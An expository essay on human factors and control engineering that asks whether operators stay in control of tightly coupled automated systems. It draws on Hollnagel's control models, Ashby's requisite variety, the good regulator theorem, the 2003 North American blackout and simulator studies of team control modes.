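# Whether Human Operators Remain in Control of Tightly Coupled Automated Systems

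## Operators, automation and layered systems

People supervise power grids, airliners, financial markets and cloud computing services but seldom act on them by hand. These people are operators, who are responsible for keeping a running process within its goals, either by acting on it directly or through automation. Automation here means that a machine, usually a computer, performs a function that a person used to perform. This is one of several definitions that Erik Hollnagel cites in *Human factors for engineers*.

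Whether operators controlled their process used to be a fairly simple question, because the process had clear boundaries. The staff of a power station, for example, were responsible for that station. Automated systems now connect to others that different people run for different purposes, and a fault or a well-meant correction in one place can spread far before anyone understands it. The Danish psychologist Hollnagel and the American psychologist David Woods did much to shape the study of this problem. Woods worked at the Westinghouse research centre in Pittsburgh in the early 1980s.

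### One closed runway

In an invented but ordinary case, an airport with two runways loses one in mid-afternoon, when an inspection finds broken paving. Air traffic controllers must now fit every arrival onto the other runway. A sequencing program recalculates the landing order and delays most flights, some by forty minutes. The airport's gate program had assigned gates using the old order, so it starts moving flights to other gates, and an aircraft that has moved up the queue lands before its gate is free. At an airline's operations centre, a third program compares each crew's hours on duty with the legal limit. A crew that had thirty minutes to spare that morning can no longer fly its next leg, so the aircraft stays where it is. By evening, airports with undamaged runways are cancelling flights.

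Landings, gates, crews and the wider flight schedule are layers. Each layer has its own controllers and time scale, and relies on other layers or serves them. Air traffic controllers think in seconds and minutes, gate staff in tens of minutes, and crew planners in hours. Problems can also spread from crews back to landings. An aircraft without a crew occupies a gate that another flight needs, so that flight waits on the taxiway. If enough flights wait there, the air traffic controllers have to slow the landings again, even though the remaining runway could take more. The layers are interdependent, meaning that the state of each affects what the others can do.

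Hollnagel and Lind (1982), in *Self-reference as a problem in the control of complex systems*, describe control in general terms. A controller C can manipulate the inputs x of a process A and observe its outputs y. The rest of the environment, B, disturbs the process through a further set of inputs, z. C chooses x to keep y close to a goal despite z. To do this, C needs some model of what it controls so that it can predict the effect of a given x. C may be a person, a machine or the two together.

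For the air traffic controllers, the process A is the stream of arriving aircraft, x is the speeds and headings they assign, the output y is the radar picture, and the disturbance z includes the broken paving. The same scheme applies to both the landings (subscript 1) and the gates (subscript 2). The output of the landings, y₁, is part of the disturbance at the gates, z₂, and y₂ is in turn part of z₁. Each controller can therefore act sensibly on one process and still disturb the other.

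Controllers can deal with a disturbance through feedback or feedforward. Feedback corrects a deviation once it is visible, so it always comes late. For example, a controller notices that the gap between two aircraft is shrinking and tells the second to slow down. Feedforward acts beforehand on a prediction, as when a crew planner hears that a runway repair will take three hours and calls in a reserve crew before anyone runs out of duty time. This depends on an accurate forecast. If the runway reopens after twenty minutes, the planner has used up a reserve crew unnecessarily. Hollnagel describes the control of a process as a delicate balance between feedback and feedforward.

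Delay matters a lot to that balance, and it grows with distance from the work. Hollnagel (2024), writing for people in air traffic management, describes air transport as nested feedback loops. Pilots and controllers see the effects of their actions almost at once. Managers learn of them later, from reports that others have filtered and interpreted. A government regulator may wait months or years to find out whether a recommendation had any effect.

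### Manual control, supervision and supervision in a network

In manual control the operator senses, decides and acts. Hollnagel divides this work into four activities, each guided by the next. Tracking quickly corrects small deviations, regulating takes the process from one state to another, monitoring follows the process as a whole and selects plans for it, and targeting sets the goals. An air traffic controller with a radio, a radar screen and paper strips does nearly all of this in person. This limits the controller to as many aircraft as one person can keep in mind and talk to, but the operator knows every action taken on the process because the operator took it.

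Automation began with tracking. James Watt's flying-ball governor, a late eighteenth-century device, narrowed a steam engine's valve as the engine sped up and widened it as the engine slowed. People had previously done this by hand, less steadily. Computers later took over regulating and a good part of monitoring. The result is supervisory control, in which automation acts on the process while people set its goals, watch it and intervene.

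*Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) reports on a workshop that brought nine specialists, including Woods, to Florida in February 1983. It gives a strict and a broad definition of supervisory control. Under the strict definition, the computer acts, senses the result and corrects by itself, with only a blanket authorisation from the supervisor. Under the broad one, the computer need only condense data into a display, or expand a command into detailed actions without checking their effect. The supervisor may be unable to tell which is happening, because in both cases everything he or she sees and does passes through the computer.

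Supervision lets one operator serve many control loops at once. In Sheridan and Hennessy's account, the task becomes a cycle of five functions: planning, instructing the computer, monitoring, intervening when the automatic controller needs it, and learning from the experience to plan better. At the airport, a controller decides on a landing rate, enters it, watches the sequence, overrides it for a flight that is short of fuel, and perhaps sets a lower rate the next time a runway closes. The operator must now understand both the traffic and the program, and sees much of the traffic as the program presents it. Sheridan and Hennessy also observed that activity at one level of such a system tends to be obscure from another. This is efficient on a normal day but makes the state of the system very hard to assess on an abnormal one.

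They describe a hierarchy in which control passes one way between levels. The closed runway example does not fit this description, because the gate staff do not command the controllers and the controllers do not command the airline's crew planners, yet each group limits what the others can do. Woods and Branlat (2010), in *Hollnagel's test*, treat this as a change of scale in how densely activities depend on one another, and write that in the new systems "coupling has run amok".

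Supervising a process inside such a network lets operators control even more from one place. Within minutes of the closure, a crew planner can see which of tomorrow's first departures are at risk and reassign crews in three cities from one desk. But the same links also let other people's actions and software affect the planner's work. Operators therefore have to work out who else depends on their process, how those people and their programs will respond, and how soon the effects will come back to them. A display built for one process will show little of this. When linked processes also have little slack, so that one event quickly forces the next, they are what the sociologist Charles Perrow called tightly coupled.

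None of these stages has replaced the one before. On the day of the closure, a controller talks to individual aircraft by radio, supervises a sequencing program and copes with the state of the gates, all within the same ten minutes. The change also has no clear date, since Sheridan and Hennessy already listed coupling between subsystems as a source of complexity in 1984.

### The joint cognitive system

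Researchers traditionally studied people and machines at work by analyzing each separately. In 1951, the American psychologist Paul Fitts published a list comparing the two attribute by attribute, so that designers could assign each function to whichever did it better. From the 1970s on, researchers increasingly described the human as an information processor with limited capacity that receives signals, makes a decision and acts. This approach produces quantities that engineers can use. For example, a version of the list that Hollnagel reproduces puts human information capacity below ten bits per second, compared with megabits per second for a machine.

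In *Cognitive systems engineering* (1983, reprinted 1999), Hollnagel and Woods proposed studying man-machine systems as cognitive systems instead of decomposing them by mechanistic principles. A cognitive system is an adaptive system that uses knowledge about itself and its environment to plan and change what it does. A joint cognitive system is people and machines treated as one such system, which pursues goals and which an observer judges by what it does. In *Work with technology*, a chapter on fundamental issues in such work, the "machine" can be an aeroplane or a computer network, and the "man" can be a whole team of air traffic controllers.

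*Cognitive systems* (Bade, 2008), a review of the two books that Hollnagel and Woods later wrote on the subject, lists the motives they gave for preferring the larger unit: growing complexity, failures that followed from clumsy uses of new technology, and the limits of linear models and of the information-processing view. These are motives more than arguments. The best argument concerns substitution. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) points out that replacing one part with an equivalent works only where parts do not interact and do not wear much. If the airport replaces an experienced gate coordinator with a program that assigns gates just as well, it may still lose something else the coordinator did, such as ringing the airline when a late flight would strand its crew. The crew planner then no longer gets that warning. Comparing the coordinator and the program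 attribute by attribute would not have revealed the loss, because the warning was never part of the function being compared.

Hollnagel and Dekker also argue that the designer of a divided system ends up treating the operator as an automaton. A program is a finite automaton, with a set of states, a set of inputs it can recognise, a set of outputs, and rules that fix the next state and output from the current state and input. An input outside the set has no effect, sends the program to a default state or, if the program misreads it, puts it into a state that nobody anticipated. The operator and the program can therefore work together only if the operator responds solely in ways the designer listed in advance. That is tolerable while events stay on the designer's list, which may well include the closed runway but may not include a closed runway during a strike by gate staff.

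Hollnagel and Lind had argued more boldly in 1982 that an operator cannot be only a complicated machine, because engineers could then automate everything the operator does, yet plants still need operators. But plants may still need them only because nobody has yet automated the remaining work, or because doing so costs too much. The argument from substitution does not have this weakness, since it holds however capable the program is.

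The definition of a cognitive system has broadened. The 1983 definition, which Hollnagel and Dekker quote, required goal-oriented behaviour "based on symbol manipulation" and on knowledge of the world. By 2005, in the wording that Bade quotes, a cognitive system was one that can change its behaviour based on experience to achieve "specific anti-entropic ends", that is, to maintain order despite disturbance. The definition no longer specified how the system works internally. The University of St Andrews' *Cognitive Systems Engineering* handbook describes a cognitive system as one that can control what it does. This broader concept is easier to apply to an airport, but it also covers most living things and some machines.

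Someone also has to choose the boundary of a joint system. Hollnagel and Lind warned that their scheme depends on telling process, controller and environment apart. The gates are a source of disturbance if the boundary encloses only the controllers and their sequencing program, but they are part of what the joint system controls if it encloses the whole airport. In a network of layers, no boundary is obviously right, and whether the joint system is judged to be in control can depend on the one chosen.

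The case for the joint view rests more on arguments and field experience of this sort than on experiments that compare it with its rival, but practitioners have adopted it anyway. IFATCA's *Joint Cognitive Human Machine Systems* (2024), guidance from the international federation of air traffic controllers' associations, rejects scales of automation that end with removing the operator, and asks for technology that amplifies human abilities. A controllers' federation has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but its main reason does not depend on that interest. It argues that designers who want to do without an operator must foresee every situation, which is impossible in aviation.

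### Hollnagel's two questions

For any change in technology, Hollnagel asks what it means to be in control and how control can be amplified. Woods and Branlat begin their paper with these questions and credit him with showing that the answers lie in properties that emerge from the whole system at work, rather than in the technology itself.

Two airports could run the same sequencing program, set to land aircraft as fast as the open runway allows, and get different results. If one has spare gates and its airlines keep reserve crews, the program helps, and the controllers can meet the afternoon's goals. If the other has neither, the faster landings fill its taxiways, and within an hour the controllers are reacting to a jam that their own program helped to create. Inspecting the program alone could not have predicted this difference, because the software is identical and the controllers are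 perhaps equally skilled.

Hollnagel and Woods, in the first of the books that Bade reviews, distinguish a tool that amplifies control, by extending what the operator can do to the process, from one that interprets the process for the operator. With the second kind, the operator experiences the display and may understand only what it presents. A program can therefore save an operator a great deal of work without amplifying control. For layered systems, Woods and Branlat's answer to both questions depends on the operators' ability to find their way among the dependencies.

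Hollnagel's questions combine three issues that require different kinds of work. The first is what a joint system must be able to do before anyone can say its operators are in control, and what an observer could measure to find out. The second is whether a particular piece of automation gives operators more or less control by those criteria. Researchers need experiments and accident records to answer this, and the answer may differ from one airport to the next. The third is design, because knowing that a sequencing program weakens control does not tell an engineer what to build in its place. An engineer who begins with the design before settling the criteria can easily mistake whatever improvement it brings, such as shorter delays, for control.

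## The conditions for being in control

Controlling any process requires a goal, a means of acting on the process, a model of how it behaves, and observation of its state. The MIT safety engineer Nancy Leveson calls these the goal, action, model and observability conditions in *Engineering a Safer World* (2012). Wahlström and Rollenhagen, who write mainly about nuclear power, give nearly the same list in *Safety management* (2014), but two of their conditions are stricter.

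Leveson requires only that the controller can affect the state of the process. Wahlström and Rollenhagen require controllability, which means that the available inputs can bring the process to the desired state. Their condition is more useful. Air traffic controllers who can only slow arriving aircraft can affect the queue, but they cannot clear it if forty flights an hour approach a runway that can take thirty.

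Leveson uses a goal, such as holding a temperature at a set point, while Wahlström and Rollenhagen use a preference relation. It separates desired outcomes from undesired ones, and can also weigh the cost of the inputs and the time the process spends outside its limits. This matters whenever an operator has to spend money to keep control. For example, a crew planner who calls in every reserve crew at the first sign of trouble may meet today's goal but spend an unreasonable amount.

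Both lists give only necessary conditions. Wahlström and Rollenhagen doubt that anyone can state sufficient conditions for the safety of a whole system, because a critic can always suggest an unknown sequence of events that ends in an accident.

### How control fails when one condition is missing

**Goal.** Johansson, Hollnagel and Granlund (2002), in *The Control of Unpredictable Systems*, describe a large forest fire in Sweden that spread so fast that the commanders lost contact with their brigades. When the wind changes, the aim in such a fire can shift from putting it out to getting people away from it. The crews had no agreed aim, so they carried on under their own local assumptions, and some found themselves surrounded by fire, though nobody was seriously hurt. The missing goal was only one cause, since the crews also lacked contact and a good understanding of how the fire was developing.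 To isolate the effect of a missing goal, suppose that after the runway closure everyone at the airport can see, predict and direct every flight, but nobody has decided whether to protect the long-haul departures or to keep the average delay low. One controller holds short flights back to make room for a long one, and the next controller releases them, so their work serves neither aim even though each is competent.

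**Action.** *Safety III* (Leveson, 2020) describes an Airbus A320 that landed at Warsaw in 1993. The pilots needed reverse thrust to slow down, but the computers blocked it because they still registered the aircraft as airborne. The pilots had a goal, knew they were on the ground, and knew what reverse thrust would do, but they could not use it. This condition can also fail in an office. Wahlström and Rollenhagen apply their list of conditions to a small group that studies incidents and recommends changes to a plant. If managers file the group's reports without acting on them, the group has no control over the plant, however good its analysis.

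**Model.** The software controlling the descent engines of NASA's Mars Polar Lander mistook sensor noise for a sign that the craft had landed, and shut the engines down while it was still descending. In Leveson's account, a controller's model covers both how the process works and what state it is in now, so an operator can understand the process and still have a wrong model. Her other example in *Engineering a Safer World* is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, whose captain left the mooring believing that the doors to the car deck were shut. He presumably knew what open doors would do to a ferry, but the bridge had no indicator to show whether they were open. The case therefore illustrates missing observation at least as well as a wrong model.

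**Observation.** A process is observable if its state can be worked out from its outputs. A program called a state estimator can infer the state from readings collected over time, so it need not be measured directly. Wahlström and Rollenhagen note that a broken feedback path is a common flaw in control loops. Without feedback, an operator can still apply responses worked out in advance. Nuclear plants handled emergencies this way before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, on the reasoning that a response calculated beforehand would be better than one improvised under pressure. But this requires a prepared response for every possible situation, and the operator must still recognise which one has occurred.

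Good control can weaken observation. Johansson, Hollnagel and Granlund cite Weinberg and Weinberg's "fundamental regulator paradox". A regulator's task is to remove variation, which is also its main source of information about how well it is working. For example, a gate coordinator whose plan has absorbed every delay for a month has learned little about how close the plan came to failing.

### Requisite variety

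An operator may meet all four conditions and still have too few responses for the disturbances that arise. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), the British cybernetician W. Ross Ashby worked out how many responses are needed. He set out the problem as a table with a row for each disturbance, a column for each response, and the resulting outcome in each cell. When a disturbance occurs, the controller picks one cell in the row for that disturbance.

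Ashby assumes that no column contains the same outcome twice, so a controller who always gave the same response would get a different outcome from every disturbance. With R columns, any one outcome appears at most R times, so the controller can produce it for at most R of the disturbances. If there are D disturbances, there must be at least D/R different outcomes, rounded up to a whole number.

Suppose that a gate coordinator faces 12 distinct disruptions and has 3 responses: send the arriving flight to another gate, hold it on the taxiway, or tow the parked aircraft away. However skilled the coordinator is, at least 12/3 = 4 different outcomes will remain. If only one outcome is acceptable, the coordinator can achieve it for at most 3 of the 12 disruptions, and would need 12 responses to achieve it for all of them. If the airport relaxes its goal and accepts four different outcomes, three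 responses may be enough, but this depends on which outcome each response produces for each disruption, because four is only the minimum.

Ashby usually measures variety by its logarithm, which turns the division into a subtraction:

V_O ≥ V_D − V_R

Here V_D, V_R and V_O are the logarithms of the numbers of disturbances, responses and outcomes. In bits, 12 disturbances come to about 3.58 and 3 responses to about 1.58. The difference is 2 bits, or four outcomes, as before.

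The bound assumes that no outcome repeats within a column. In many real processes, though, different disturbances lead to the same outcome even if nobody responds. At an airport with spare gates, a flight that is five minutes late and one that is twenty minutes late may both park without any intervention. Ashby shows that if each outcome appears k times in a column, the bound becomes V_O ≥ V_D − log k − V_R. With k = 2, the coordinator's minimum falls from four outcomes to two, so slack can take the place of responses. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, an online reference entry, gives the example of a bacterium that copes with a fairly complex environment using only two actions, moving about at random either more or less. The entry says this contradicts Ashby's slogan that only variety can destroy variety. It does, but the theorem still holds, because the bacterium's surroundings do not satisfy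 the assumption about columns.

Responses also count only if the controller can match them to disturbances, so control is limited by the information the controller receives. One of Ashby's exercises concerns a general who faces ten enemy divisions, each of which can vary its manoeuvres by a million bits a day. His intelligence arrives through ten signallers, who each send 60 letters a minute for eight hours a day at 2 bits a letter. That makes 576,000 bits a day against ten million, or less than 6 per cent of what complete regulation would require. Doubling his army would not improve this figure. Similarly, an operator with fifty switches and a display that distinguishes only "normal" from "fault" can use that display to choose between only two responses.

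Hollnagel restates the law in everyday language, saying that control will be lost if something happens that the regulator cannot recognise or cannot respond to. This is a good warning, but it goes further than the theorem, since slack may absorb an event that nobody recognised. Ashby stresses that the theorem does not depend on experiment, because it is a statement about how one can arrange things in a table. In practice, nobody can calculate D for a real airport, because nobody can list every disturbance that might strike it. The law is more useful for comparisons. For instance, it can show that a new program has raised the minimum if it doubles the kinds of disruption and adds no response or slack.

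### What Conant and Ashby proved

The best-known argument for the model condition is a theorem in Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970). The theorem is much weaker than the claim in the title.

The theorem concerns a system whose state S varies at random, a regulator that produces a response R, and an outcome Z that S and R together determine. Here, a regulator is optimal if it makes the entropy of Z as low as possible, which means that the outcomes are as predictable as the regulator can make them. According to the theorem, the simplest optimal regulator gives one fixed response to each state of the system, so R is a function of S.

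To prove this, suppose that an optimal regulator sometimes gives one response and sometimes another to the same state, and that the two responses lead to different outcomes. One of these outcomes is at least as likely overall as the other. The regulator could more often choose the response that leads to it, which would make the distribution of outcomes more uneven and so lower its entropy. But an optimal regulator already keeps that entropy as low as possible, so all the responses it uses in a given state must lead to the same outcome. Choosing among them at random has no benefit, and a simpler regulator would always use the same one.

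Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model of the system because its responses are a function of the system's states. This is a very weak sense of "model". *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, an essay that reconstructs the proof, points out that the function may give the same response to every state, in which case it is hard to see what the regulator models. The essay also notes that the proof assumes the regulator can observe the system's state perfectly, which operators rarely can. Low entropy also doesn't guarantee success, since a thermostat that reliably heats a living room to 350°F has extremely predictable outcomes.

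The theorem also does not cover every good regulator. Conant and Ashby say that other regulators may do equally well while being "unnecessarily complex". Even so, they conclude that the theorem makes model-building compulsory for anyone who designs a regulator, and people still cite the paper's title as if it were the result. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) states the theorem as "every good regulator must contain a model of its system". Hollnagel mistakenly quotes the title as another way of expressing requisite variety. Ashby's law of requisite variety limits what a given number of responses can achieve, while the 1970 theorem describes the simplest way to use them.

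In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove that an observer can always interpret a good regulator as having beliefs about its environment that it updates consistently as information comes in. They count an agent as a good regulator if, from some set of starting conditions, it and its environment stay within acceptable states indefinitely. The observer supplies the interpretation, however, and it may be trivial. For example, a doorstop qualifies as a good regulator because it holds the door, and an observer may credit it with the unchanging belief that the door is in an acceptable position. A detective who rules out suspects one by one also qualifies, with attributed beliefs that change with the evidence.

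Operators need a model because they must predict what an action will do, as Hollnagel and Lind argued. This practical reason is better than the mathematical argument, which does not show that operators need a model in the ordinary sense. Accidents like the loss of the Mars Polar Lander show how much harm wrong beliefs about a process can do. Operators who never need to choose between actions, because slack or a fixed rule is enough, can manage with much less.

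### Time

A controller can meet all four conditions and still be too slow. Operators have to evaluate what has happened, select a response and carry it out before the process leaves its acceptable limits:

time to evaluate + time to select + time to act ≤ time available

The time to act must include the wait for the action to take effect. *Engineering a Safer World* distinguishes three delays in the control loop. Dead time is the wait before the equipment responds to a command, time constants determine how quickly the process then changes, and feedback delays arise because sensors take readings only at intervals. Lecture slides on Leveson's method from MIT OpenCourseWare list a potentially safe command that comes too late as unsafe, alongside a required command that never comes.

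Designers can reduce the time operators need to respond or increase the time available. The nuclear industry increases the time available through its grace rule, which Wahlström and Rollenhagen describe. Engineers design the plant so that it needs no manual action for a minimum period after a disturbance, often thirty minutes. The rule is based on the assumption that people need time to understand what they are looking at.

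Invented numbers can illustrate the effect of a second layer. A gate coordinator learns that a flight will reach its gate in 12 minutes and that another aircraft is still parked there. Evaluating the conflict takes 3 minutes, selecting a response takes 2, and towing the parked aircraft away takes 5. The total is 10 minutes, so the coordinator is in control with 2 minutes to spare.

Now suppose the coordinator may tow the aircraft only after the airline's crew program confirms that the aircraft is not about to leave by itself. The program updates every 4 minutes, so confirmation takes 0 to 4 minutes, and the total is now between 10 and 14 minutes. If conflicts arise at random points in the program's cycle, the coordinator will be too late about half the time.

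| | One layer | With the crew program |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluate | 3 min | 3 min |
| Wait for confirmation | none | 0–4 min |
| Select | 2 min | 2 min |
| Act | 5 min | 5 min |
| Total | 10 min | 10–14 min |
| Available | 12 min | 12 min |

The coordinator is as skilled as before and still has a goal, a tug, a sound understanding of the gates and a view of them. The crew program is fast enough for crew planners, who work in hours. Testing each layer separately would reveal nothing wrong. Other layers can also cut the time available. If the landing sequence changes and the flight arrives 3 minutes early, the coordinator has only 9 minutes for a 10-minute job, even if the airline answers instantly.

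An operator with just enough time is also likely to control the system less well than one with plenty. Hollnagel's control modes describe these degrees of control.

### What being in control is not

Authority is permission to act without someone else's approval, and it can exist without control. An airport duty manager may have the power to cancel any flight but not know which cancellations would free a crew. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) quotes an example a United States delegation gave in international talks on autonomous weapons. In that example, an operator who reflexively presses a button to approve every strike the system recommends exercises little, if any, judgment. The operator has authority over each strike and a means of stopping it, but no working model with which to decide.

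Such an operator is also "in the loop" in the common sense of the phrase, because the system waits for a human input. Hollnagel's stricter definition requires a person to continuously receive feedback and be able to use it to choose a suitable response. This comes close to being in control, but it does not require the response to come in time. The gate coordinator who waits for the crew program receives feedback and chooses a suitable response, but does so 2 minutes too late. Control also does not always require being in the loop at every moment, because feedforward does not wait for feedback.

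The American engineer Mica Endsley defined situation awareness as perceiving what is going on, understanding what it means and projecting what will happen next, and most researchers use her definition. Situation awareness covers observation and much of the model condition, but it does not include any means of action. The pilots at Warsaw could therefore have been well aware that the runway was running out and still not have been in control.

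Responsibility concerns who must answer for the result, and an organisation that assigns it without giving control has mostly decided whom to blame. The *Herald of Free Enterprise* left its mooring with its doors open even though the captain was responsible for the ship. An organisation can assign responsibility by changing a job description, but it can give operators control only by changing what they can see, know and do, or how long they have to do it.

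### Meaningful human control

Philosophers and lawyers use a related term, meaningful human control, which became prominent in the debate over autonomous weapons. In a 2018 paper, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for it. The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings. The tracing condition requires that the system's actions be traceable to at least one person who helped design it or uses it, and who understands what it can do and recognises their own moral responsibility for its effects.

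Neither condition requires anyone to operate the system while it runs. A program that sequences landings could meet both if it gives priority to an aircraft carrying a patient because its designers built it to do so, and if a manager who understands the program accepts responsibility for using it. But that manager may be unable to see or change the queue while the program runs, and would then not be in control of the landings in the sense used by Leveson or by Wahlström and Rollenhagen.

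An operator can also be in control of a system that does not track the reasons that ought to govern it. The four conditions require a goal but do not restrict which one, so an operator who sends every delay to one rival airline, promptly and with full knowledge, is in control of the queue. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven ask whether a system's conduct responds to the right human reasons and can be traced to a responsible person. The engineering conditions concern whether someone can keep a process within its goals, whatever those are. An inquiry after an accident may well need to examine both kinds of control, and evidence of one does not establish the other.

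### The blackout of August 2003

On the afternoon of 14 August 2003, a power failure that began in northern Ohio spread across the north-eastern United States and Ontario, cutting off electricity to about 50 million people. The final report of the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, published in April 2004, reconstructs what happened in the control room of FirstEnergy, the utility that supplied Cleveland and Akron.

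Shortly after 14:14, the alarm software in that control room stopped working. It gave no warning that it had failed, and the operators kept relying on it. Between 15:05 and 15:41, three major transmission lines touched overgrown trees and disconnected one after another, and each loss pushed more power onto the remaining lines. The operators received no alarm for any of them. Just before 16:06, another major line overloaded and disconnected, and within minutes the failures cascaded far beyond Ohio.

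The operators had a goal, to keep voltages and line loads within limits, and a means of action, cutting off some customers to relieve the lines. According to the task force's simulations, cutting about 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron in time could have prevented the wider blackout. The operators did not try this because they did not know there was an emergency. They initially had time to act, since the cascade began an hour after the first of the three lines was lost.

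The operators lacked observation, and matters were worse because the alarm system had failed silently. On a quiet afternoon, a working alarm system and a failed one both show nothing. In Ashby's terms, a channel that shows the same thing whatever happens carries no information, so the operators could not use it to match any response to any disturbance. They also had the telephone. A neighbouring utility rang at 14:32 about a line that had briefly disconnected, and other calls followed, but the callers' reports conflicted with screens that the operators had no reason to doubt. It was about 15:42 before an operator told the company's computer staff that the screens did not seem to be updating. Those staff had already restarted a failed server at 15:08, but had not asked the control room whether the alarms were back.

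A second organisation, the Midwest Independent System Operator, should have been able to see the trouble. It oversaw the reliability of the region's grid and had a state estimator of the kind that Wahlström and Rollenhagen describe. The estimator was out of effective use for most of the afternoon, partly because an analyst had switched off its automatic runs to correct a problem and forgotten to switch them back on.

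FirstEnergy's operators lacked observation during the blackout, but their model of the network was also poor even before the alarms failed. The task force also found that the company had not properly studied the network's weaknesses around Cleveland and Akron, and that its voltage limits did not reflect what the network needed to remain stable. Working alarms would have shown the operators that the lines were out, but not necessarily how many customers they had to cut off, or how soon.

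## Degrees of control and how they are measured

An operator with two minutes to respond is likely to do the first thing that comes to mind, while one with an hour can compare several responses and work out their consequences. Hollnagel's Contextual Control Model, published in 1993, treats such differences as degrees of control. Researchers have since used it to code what teams do in simulators and exercises, so it can also be used to measure control.

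### The cycle and the four modes

The model starts from a cycle that Hollnagel adapted from the psychologist Ulric Neisser's account of perception. An operator acts on their understanding of the situation. The action and any outside disturbances produce events in the process, and feedback about these events changes the operator's understanding, which guides the next action. For example, a gate coordinator might send for a tug because they think a parked aircraft is staying, then cancel the tug when the pilots radio that they are about to leave.

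Operators go round this cycle whether they are doing well or badly. Hollnagel distinguishes four control modes by how they do it. In their 2005 book, Hollnagel and Woods use four parameters to tell the modes apart:

| Control mode | Number of goals | Subjectively available time | Evaluation of outcomes | Choice of action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic | Several | Abundant | Elaborate | From models and predictions |
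| Tactical | Several, but limited | Adequate | Detailed | From plans and experience |
| Opportunistic | One or two, competing | Just adequate | Concrete | From habit or association |
| Scrambled | One, perhaps irrelevant to the task | Inadequate | Rudimentary | Random |

On the afternoon of the runway closure, a coordinator in strategic control would look ahead to the evening's departures and keep two gates free for them. One in tactical control would follow the airport's plan for a closed runway. One in opportunistic control would deal with whichever pilot was complaining on the radio. One in scrambled control might reassign gates without checking whether they were empty.

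Time is the most important of the four parameters, because an operator short of time cannot search for information, compare options or check results. Hollnagel means the time the operator thinks is available. A correct action brings the goal closer, so the operator feels less rushed and can move to a higher control mode, while a wrong action uses up time and can push the operator further down.

It is less clear whether a higher mode is always better. In 1993 Hollnagel called strategic control "the ideal to strive for", but in their later book he and Woods did not rank the modes and treated the appropriate level of control as dependent on context. For example, pilots with a fire on board should not spend ten minutes comparing airports.

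### Four loops at once

Operators usually do several things at once, and may do some better than others. Hollnagel and Woods's Extended Control Model therefore has four control loops running in parallel, one for each activity that Hollnagel found in manual control: targeting, monitoring, regulating and tracking. In a cockpit, these could be choosing the destination, planning the route, setting a lower speed and holding it. Goals pass down from targeting towards tracking, and observations pass back up.

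People and machines can divide the control loops in different ways, and the division can change during a flight. An autopilot usually tracks the heading that a pilot sets. If it stops, the pilots have to notice the deviation and steer by hand, which leaves them less attention for planning. Hollnagel and Woods thought that several loops were essential, but that there need not be exactly four.

All four loops belong to one joint system, such as two pilots and their aircraft, whereas the landings and gates at the airport are layers with separate controllers.

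### Teams on a simulated gas network

In *Testing Hollnagel’s Contextual Control Model* (2001), Stanton, Ashleigh and colleagues reported what they considered the first independent test of the model. After an hour's training, 24 teams of four people, mostly students, ran a simulated gas network for about an hour. Each team member managed one area and had to keep its pressure between 10 and 38 bar while demand changed without warning. Changes to the total flow were expensive, so a team did best if one member's increase offset another's decrease.

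Half the teams shared a room, and the other half worked in separate rooms linked by video and telephone. Within each half, some teams saw a three-dimensional picture of the pipes and others saw a hexagon that changed shape as the network moved away from its best state.

One researcher watched the recordings and assigned each team a mode for every minute. A second researcher coded three of the 24 tapes, and the two sets of codes had a rank correlation of 0.79. This is high, but rank correlation doesn't measure whether the coders chose the same mode. It could be perfect even if one coder always chose the mode just below the other's choice.

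Hollnagel predicted that teams would move through the modes in order. Stanton and colleagues recorded 280 changes of mode, of which 275 were between neighbouring modes. Two of the exceptions were drops from strategic to opportunistic control, and three were drops from tactical to scrambled, which the hypothesis allows to some extent. Teams never skipped a mode on the way up. They left scrambled control 45 times, but regained strategic control only 5 times after leaving it 19 times.

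This is good evidence that the modes form an ordered scale. It is weaker evidence for Hollnagel's account of why teams move along that scale, because almost anything that changes gradually would give the same result. Outdoor temperatures sorted into four bands, for example, would also move mostly between neighbouring bands.

Time spent in each mode also differed between working arrangements. Teams in one room spent more time in tactical control than separated teams with the hexagon, and less time in scrambled control than separated teams with the picture. Stanton and colleagues concluded that sharing a room was better. This assumes that tactical control is preferable to scrambled control, which they did not test by comparing each team's modes with how well it ran the network.

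### The Lund protocol

The gas network study relied on a coder's overall judgement of each minute. Lindbom, Bergström and Henriqson used explicit scoring rules instead in *How to assess team performance in terms of control* (2012). They developed the rules at Lund University and piloted them with two groups of eleven experienced Swedish firefighters on a course for fire officers. Each group acted as the headquarters staff for two simulated accidents, first a plane crash and then a crash involving a truck carrying hazardous goods.

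For every five minutes of video, an evaluator recorded whether the group sought information, compared alternatives, followed a known procedure, or dropped its plans because something like a ringing telephone demanded attention. After the exercise, the group answered a questionnaire about matters that are hard to observe, such as its goals and whether it had enough time. Each answer counts towards one or more modes, and an answer that fits two modes adds half a point to each. The score for a mode is then

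score = (points from observation) / 4 + (points from the questionnaire) / 9

and the mode with the highest score wins.

In one exercise, the first group's opportunistic score for minutes 25 to 30 was 2/4 + 3.8/9 = 0.92, well above its scores for the other modes. In the next five minutes the group sought no information, which counted toward the scrambled score, and the evaluator could not tell whether it compared alternatives. The opportunistic score fell to 3.8/9 = 0.42 and the scrambled score rose to 1/4 + 2.8/9 = 0.56, so the group dropped from the opportunistic mode to the scrambled mode. This drop depended on the missing observation, because if the evaluator had seen the group accept the first available alternative, as it had just before, the opportunistic score would have been 0.67 and the group would have stayed in the opportunistic mode.

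In the plane crash exercise, the first group mostly stayed around opportunistic control, with three five-minute spells of scrambled control, while the second group was tactical throughout. Both groups were mainly tactical in the other exercise. The instructors also thought the second group did better and that both improved. But the first group's low scores came from the only session with an English questionnaire, which its members struggled to understand. The people playing the outside world also put more pressure on groups that were coping well, although this would tend to narrow the gap between the groups.

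Lindbom and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether different evaluators would agree, and they say future work should compare the modes with outcomes such as mission success. They repeat that no mode is preferable in itself, but their protocol ranks the modes from 1 to 4, with higher numbers meaning more control.

### Airline crews and unexpected failures

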